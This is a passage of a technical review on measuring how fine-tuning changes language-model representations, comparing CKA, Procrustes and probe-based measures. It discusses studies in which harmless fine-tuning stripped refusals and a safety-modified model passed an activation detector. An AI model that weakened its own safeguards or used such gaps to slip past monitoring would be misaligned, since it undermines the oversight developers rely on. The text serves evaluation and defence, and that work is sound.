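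One method raises the model's error on the targeted material and uses a KL penalty to protect the rest. This lowered accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to 9.1% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and to 9.0% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy on the material to be kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2% in both cases. The two models were about equally damaged by these scores. After fine-tuning, the model trained at the lower rate reached 81.1% accuracy on the targeted material, while the other reached 1.7%.

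Xu and colleagues looked for an internal measure that could distinguish such cases in advance. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most and measured how far the average activation had moved within that plane. They then averaged these distances over the layers. The table gives the results for the same method without the KL penalty.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Internal distance before relearning |
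|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |

CKA showed the same pattern. It stayed close to 1 where the damage was reversible and remained low where it was not.

The internal distance clearly separates the model that didn't recover, despite large variation between runs. But in this table, accuracy after unlearning ranks the three models in the same order. The distance is also in the units of the activations, so a value of 133 in Yi-6B can't be compared directly with distances in another model. A sixfold difference in learning rate is also easy to detect, so a harder test would use models that had moved equally far but differed in how well they recovered.

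A large internal distance also didn't mean that unlearning had succeeded. The model that failed to recover also had near-zero accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep. Developers want a model to lose the targeted material permanently, with little damage elsewhere. Xu and colleagues did not see this in their main experiments, where a tenth of the targeted material was enough to restore performance.

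A method that updates only selected weights came closest. It cut accuracy on the targeted material to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the material to be kept fell by 14 percentage points, and the test did not include retraining on the targeted material itself, the most effective way to recover it.

A model that relearns the targeted material may be recovering old knowledge or learning it from scratch. Lee and colleagues could tell these apart because they had an oracle model that had never seen Korean. Xu's experiments lack such a comparison, but the most damaged models failed to relearn in the same amount of training, which suggests that the others had kept something useful.

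### A probe that detects any fine-tuning

A high probe score can be just as misleading about behaviour. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five language models, training one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Zolfaghari then used linear probes to try to distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

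The probes' AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random dishonest example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In four of the five models, perfect separation appeared within the first three layers, and the probes worked almost as well on a different set of questions.

Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these two apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. One should therefore expect a near-perfect score for any two fine-tuned copies, whatever they learned.

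A tiny change can produce such a score. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates by a tenth of its standard deviation. It would be hard to tell the activations before and after fine-tuning apart from any single coordinate, but a probe can add up all the shifts. Along the probe's direction, the two sets of activations are √4096 × 0.1 = 6.4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC above 0.9999.

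Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this adapter fingerprint, because the average cosine between the two directions was below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of adapters may have its own arbitrary fingerprint. The directions for two pairs would then be nearly perpendicular even if neither had anything to do with honesty. A better test would be to train many honest and many dishonest adapters, fit the probe on some of them, and see whether it could classify the rest.

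Other results also leave it unclear what the direction represents. On reworded versions of the original questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which is strange given that the probe worked on new subjects. The adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, since the original computing environment had been lost, and this could explain the drop. Adding the direction to the activations had no reliable effect on how often the models answered wrongly, and strong additions often reduced their text to repetition.

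### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some activation differences show what a model has learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used an average difference to recover text resembling the training data, and also tested how useful these differences are to an investigator. The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each of which had learned something specific, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word.

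An AI agent received the tokens and sample texts that the traces produced, and could ask the model up to five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One model had developed a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the agent identified this preference from the traces without asking any questions.

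The traces also affected the models' predictions. The researchers took the component of a fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse but improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models tested this way. The improvement suggests that fine-tuning had led the models to predict their special subject in all kinds of text.

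The strength of a trace is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Training a base model to act as a chat assistant changes its behaviour greatly, but it left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers compared base models with copies that had both chat training and narrow fine-tuning, the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

Averaging probably explains part of this. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the average difference is that vector. If it adds *v* on some inputs and −*v* on equally many others, the average is zero, even though every activation has moved just as far. Narrow training data share a subject, which favours a constant shift, while broad training is more likely to cause changes that depend on the input. Finding no trace of fine-tuning in the average difference is therefore only weak evidence that the activations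 changed little.

### Refusal signals that survive fine-tuning

Behaviour can also change drastically while much of the relevant internal signal remains. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The models had refused almost all harmful requests, but after fine-tuning they complied with up to 85.7%. Their general abilities suffered much less, with accuracy on science questions falling by about 10%.

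To see where refusals were lost, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activation after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. At each layer, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal with the highest among tokens that begin a compliant answer. In the original model, the refusal logit became the higher of the two in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logits still rose through the network, but the compliance logits rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal logit never exceeded the compliance logit.

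They conclude that the model still represents the request as one to refuse, but that its late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. The logit lens alone doesn't establish this, because many logits may rise towards the end of a network regardless of the request. Comparing this rise with the logits of unrelated tokens would show how much of it is specific to refusal.

Patching activations between the two models suggested that refusal and compliance diverge mainly at the final layer. This finding depends on how little effect patches at earlier layers had, because a patch at the final layer must carry over nearly all of the other model's answer. Only normalization and the calculation of logits come after that layer.

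Guo and colleagues also note that refusals return easily. A few safety examples restored them, and starting each response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the compliance rate without changing any weights. The phrase is weaker evidence than the examples that some safety training survived. Qi and colleagues found that a similar opening nearly eliminated harmful output from a base model that had never had safety training, so the phrase could work even if none survived.

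A measurement on the weights also points to a change near the output. Guo and colleagues calculated how sharply the log-probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each block of weights. In one feed-forward block of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. However, sensitivity tends to rise whenever a target answer becomes less likely, so the increase could partly be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

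### Detecting altered safety training from activations

A developer who downloads a model may want to know whether someone has weakened its safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tests whether activations can reveal this faster than a long series of harmful requests. The tool runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as questions about building an explosive device and building a birdhouse. It finds the difference-of-means direction between the harmful and harmless prompts, then calculates

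separation = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average positions along the direction and σ is their typical standard deviation. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, and a value below 2 counts as a sign that safety training is missing.

Messenger applied this to 14 models, of which seven had standard instruction training, two were base models and five had altered safety training. The tool classified ten of the 14 correctly (71%) when the thresholds for each model were set on the other 13. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%.

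The separations were also imprecise. Recalculating them with resampled prompts gave 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4, more than twice the gap between the two thresholds. The separations tend to be too high as well, because the tool uses the same 16 pairs to choose the layer, fit the direction and measure the separation.

Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests. Models with lower separation complied more often, with a correlation of −0.55 (p = 0.043), so separation explained about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.42 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In one case, the method helped identify a highly compliant model that had been published as a standard instruction-tuned release. Its separation was only 1.39, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

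Altered models differed in what their activations revealed:

- In some, the separation fell to between 0.5 and 1.4, which the tool detects easily.
- In one, it was 3.33, and the direction had a cosine of only 0.30 with the original model's.
- In another, it was 4.54, a clear pass, and the cosine was 0.84.
- In the last, it was 5.45 and the direction had hardly changed, but the model complied with 97% of the harmful requests.

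Messenger counts the model with a cosine of 0.84 as detectable by comparison with a trusted original. But the tool accepts any direction with a cosine above 0.8, so it would have flagged this model only if the separation had also changed by at least 20%.

Every version of the test misses the model with a separation of 5.45. Its activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as a safe model's do, but it answered both, and 20 harmful requests were enough to reveal this. The tool reads layers between 40% and 80% of the way through a network, so it would miss a change confined to the final layers, where Guo and colleagues located the loss of refusals. It is unknown whether this model changed in that way.

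## Testing whether a distance measure tracks what matters

Messenger found the weakness in the activation test by running it on models with known behaviour. Researchers can check any distance measure this way before relying on it. The measure should give a large value for changes known to alter what a model does (sensitivity) and a small value for changes known not to (specificity).

### Sensitivity and specificity

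Ding and colleagues proposed these two tests in 2021. They applied them to CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA, using BERT, an early language model with 12 layers.

The specificity test compared BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. These models make similar predictions on ordinary text, so a layer in one should be close to the same layer in the other. Under PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of its own model than to layer 7 of the second. CKA did much better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 4 and 7 of a single model. Procrustes also placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers of a single model, but only when those layers were at least four or five apart.

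To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a linear probe could predict a film review's sentiment from the remaining components. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

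| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Of the three measures, CKA was the least affected by random seeds, but it didn't detect the damage until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ding and colleagues then combined the two tests into one score. They collected representations that varied in several ways, took the most accurate one as the reference, and calculated the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its loss of accuracy.

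| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat word-matching | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

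Procrustes never came last. In the bottom three rows, the distances were computed on ordinary inputs and the accuracy was measured on unusual ones, a situation safety evaluators often face. Every measure did badly in the last two rows.

The third row also suggests that changing the random seed may not be a trivial change. Those models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, so some of the distance between them reflected a real difference in function. Researchers need to specify which function they care about before they can call a change trivial.

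Accuracy is a coarse standard too, since many answers can change while the score stays steady, as Dutta and colleagues found.

### No overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests, using networks that classify images, text and the nodes of graphs. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it gives higher similarity to models trained in the same way than to models trained differently. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

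No measure did best on all three types of data. Averaged over the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for images. It divides the number of nearest neighbours that two networks share by the number in either network's list.

The next table shows the results for BERT models that classify film reviews. The three middle rows use a score that is 1 if every pair of models from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the share of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five models.

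| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with JS between outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Grouping by share of random training labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Grouping by reliance on a shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Grouping by altered training text | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

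The shortcut test is the closest to a safety question. The researchers added an artificial clue to the label in the training data and varied how reliable it was. A good measure should separate models that depend on the clue from models that don't. All three measures separated them perfectly for one image classifier, but none came close to perfect separation for BERT.

How the data was prepared also affected the scores. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On the random-label test for BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86.

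The answers that the benchmark treats as correct may be wrong. Two models' outputs may differ because of their final classifiers rather than the representations being tested. Researchers who group models by training assume that similar training produces similar representations, but Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. The tests also cover only the last hidden layer of classifiers. CKA ranked first for language, which is a reason to try it on a chatbot, but the ranking doesn't show that CKA would detect when a chatbot had stopped refusing requests.

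### Separating model families

In September 2025, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used a different standard. They took 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels, and tested how well each measure separated the families. Their main score was

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(½(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of similarity within a family, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those between families. RSA scored 3.95, Procrustes 3.03, and linear predictivity, which fits a regression from one representation to the other, 2.02. Soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, scored 3.59. In an extended version, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, added linear CKA, which scored 3.91.

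A high d′ is good only if model families should look different. Wu and colleagues concede that this expectation comes from human intuition and that models from different families may converge. Suppose two families had learned the same features but stretched them differently. Linear predictivity would rate them as similar, which is correct if the goal is to compare the information they contain, but this would lower its d′. Separation is also a weak standard for comparing fine-tuned models, since Zolfaghari's control with unrelated adapters showed that a probe can separate almost any two copies.

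### What unrelated representations score

Even a measure that passes these tests needs a null baseline, the score it gives to representations with no relationship. For CKA this can be very high. Suppose two networks each produce *d* independent random numbers of equal variance for each of *n* inputs. In the formula for CKA, the top, ‖YᵀX‖², averages about nd². The bottom is about nd(n + d), so

CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

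Two unrelated networks with 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of 0.80 when measured on 1,000 inputs, 0.29 on 10,000, and 0.04 on 100,000.

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each network's table of dot products has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. The two tables look alike even though the networks' representations are unrelated.

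The baseline also makes real differences look smaller. If matching coordinates in the two networks have a correlation of 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25. But with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the measured CKA is about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated networks.

Real activations have very unequal variances, which lowers the baseline. The formula still works approximately if you replace *d* with the effective dimension, which is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the principal components. With an effective dimension of 100 and 1,000 inputs, the baseline is 0.09. Two models of the same width can therefore have very different baselines.

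Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the baseline from the data instead:

1. Calculate the similarity of the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one, so that "cat" in the first network may line up with "truck" in the second, and calculate the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them.
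5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where *s* is the original score, or zero if *s* is below τ.

In the example above, τ is close to 0.80, so the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value. Shuffling works for any similarity measure with a known maximum, and 200 shuffles of a CKA comparison took 20 milliseconds on an old graphics card. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if a test set contains five paraphrases of each request, researchers should shuffle each set of five as a block.

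Neighbour-based measures have a much lower baseline, which depends only on *k* and the number of inputs, as with top-k overlap. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the baseline is 0.01, however wide the networks are.

### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. This favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. Two 4-layer models have 16 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

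Gröger and colleagues repeat the entire search for the highest-scoring pair after each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, record the highest score among all pairs, and use the recorded scores from all the shuffles to set the threshold. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest corrected score doesn't account for the search.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

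These corrections changed a well-known conclusion. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of models. They calculated how strongly the similarity between a language model and a vision model correlated with the language model's capability, before and after correction. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.

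| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After the correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared in the global measures, which use the similarities among all inputs, but survived in the nearest-neighbour measures. Every pair of models was still more alike than chance under both kinds of measure, so the correction removed most of the global evidence of convergence but not the evidence of similarity. A version of CKA that responds mainly to the exact distances between close neighbours showed almost no agreement. The models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

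Gröger and colleagues say their conclusion refines the hypothesis, because full convergence would also imply shared neighbours. Two later papers dispute whether the agreement is only local.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that switching between nearest neighbours and CKA changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore tests a measure that is global but ignores sizes. For each model, the measure finds the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs into one network, then counts the links that two models share. After correction, this overlap still generally rose with capability, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree.

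*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that this measure is less global than it looks. The shortest network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that the models shared were of this kind. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size.

Shi and colleagues also come closest to defending global convergence. They argue that the correction for choosing among layers can itself remove a trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another pair is unrelated but scores 0.40 by chance. The correction uses the highest real score, 0.50, and the highest chance score, 0.40, which gives a corrected result of 0.17. If a larger model raises the second pair's chance level to 0.49, the corrected result falls to 0.02,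 even though the first pair matches as well as before.

Something like this may have happened with the LLaMA-1 language models. Correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of each model alone. But when they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language models or at the end, the trend kept its original sign after correction, so global convergence is an open question. The evidence for shared neighbours is stronger, but the amount of overlap depends on the settings. With a fixed number of neighbours, overlap falls as the test set grows, at least partly because the ten nearest of 10,000 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,000.

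### When inputs matter more than the measure

All these tests take the inputs as given. Khaous and Wisniewski could test the choice of inputs because they had a reference from outside the models. Phoneticians can place each vowel on a two-dimensional map using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which ordinary signal processing recovers from a recording. A model that represents vowels accurately should place them at relative distances similar to those on the map.

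Under three standard measures, trained speech models matched the map better than simple spectral features did. To compare the measures, Khaous and Wisniewski expressed the gap under each measure as a share of the range between an untrained network and a perfect match. The gap was 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes.

The choice of vowels had a much larger effect. Random sets of five English vowel categories produced the average difference of 0.146 mentioned earlier, compared with a gap of 0.0545. Such sets can be unrealistic, but requiring the vowels to be as spread out as those of real languages removed only a fifth of the variation. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005.

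Rankings varied less with the choice of vowels than the size of the gap did. With 14 categories, the rankings of 16 representations from two random choices of vowels had a correlation of 0.84, while the rankings from RSA and Procrustes had a correlation of only 0.64. With five categories, the correlation between two choices of vowels fell to 0.31. So the choice of inputs affected the size of the gap more than the choice of measure did, but it affected the ranking more only when there were few categories.

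Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of weak models most, and cut the gap between a strong model and its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224. Reporting each model's best layer also favoured trained models over spectral features, because a trained model has many layers to pick from and spectral features have only one. This accounted for 46% of the trained model's apparent margin.

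The figures for the choice of categories come only from English vowels, so they may not apply to other subjects. But the choice of inputs also affects comparisons of image models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) measured CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Similarity varied most across datasets for pairs of models that were moderately similar. It tracked differences in task performance well on datasets with a single subject, such as one kind of animal, but poorly on specialised ones such as medical images.

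### A worked case: did fine-tuning alter refusal?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on customer-service conversations and wants to know whether the training weakened the chatbot's refusals. The figures in this example are invented.

The first step is to state a claim that could turn out false, such as "the new model answers harmful requests that the original refused, and it does so because it no longer marks them as harmful". The first half is about behaviour, so the company can test it by counting refusals. It needs a distance between activations only to test the second half.

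Next, the company lists the changes it wants to ignore, which might include the wording of refusals, a friendlier tone, rounding errors and the overall scale of the activations. This rules out KL divergence at the first token, which would rise if "I can't" became "Sorry, but". It also rules out raw Euclidean distance, which depends on scale. A better choice is Messenger's separation between harmful and harmless requests.

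The inputs should cover the harms that matter to the company, in the chat format its customers will use. The company might choose 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones with similar wording. It should use half of them to find the refusal direction in the original model and the other half to measure separation. Paraphrases of the same request should go in the same half.

As controls for trivial changes, the company runs the original model in another number format and fine-tunes five copies on unrelated harmless text, checking that the copies still refuse. As a control for a known change, it trains another copy on 100 harmful examples until most refusals disappear. It measures Procrustes distance as well as separation along a fixed direction, because only Procrustes distance ignores rotations.

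| Model compared with the original | Harmful requests refused | Fall in separation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, other number format | 98% | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Five harmless fine-tunes | 97–98% | 0.1–0.5 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Refusals deliberately removed | 12% | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Customer-service model | 90% | 1.6 | 0.12 |

Procrustes fails the known-change control because it gives the model without refusals the same distance as a harmless fine-tune. Its low value for the customer-service model is therefore not reassuring. Separation passes the control, but one known change is not enough, because Messenger's tool missed a model that had lost its refusals while keeping its separation. The company should remove refusals in at least one other way and check again.

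A null hypothesis that fine-tuning had no consistent effect is more useful here than one based on shuffling the inputs. Shuffling shows what two unrelated models score, and any fine-tuned copy is far more similar to the original than that. To simulate the more useful null, the company swaps the "before" and "after" activations for a random half of the requests and recalculates the fall in separation, many times over. Suppose 95% of the results lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Some of the harmless fine-tunes lie outside that range, so a result outside it shows only that something changed. The fall of 1.6 also has to exceed what harmless training produces, and it does. However, with five harmless copies, a sixth harmless copy would have the largest fall one time in six by chance. The company would need 19 harmless copies to reduce that to one in 20.

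Separation could also fall because fine-tuning rotated the representation and the old direction no longer fits. Finding the direction again in the fine-tuned model would test this. If separation along the new direction returns to its original value, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second half of the claim is wrong.

If separation stays low, an intervention can test whether the change caused the lost refusals. While the new model reads each harmful request, the company replaces the component of its activations along the refusal direction with the original model's value for the same request. If refusals rise from, say, 90% to 97%, but stay at 90% when the same replacement is made along random directions, the change in that component accounts for most of the loss. If refusals don't rise, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in later layers, as Guo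 and colleagues suggest for their fine-tuned models.

The fall from 98% to 90% amounts to about 40 requests out of 500. Someone should read those 40 answers, since some of the original refusals may have been mistakes.
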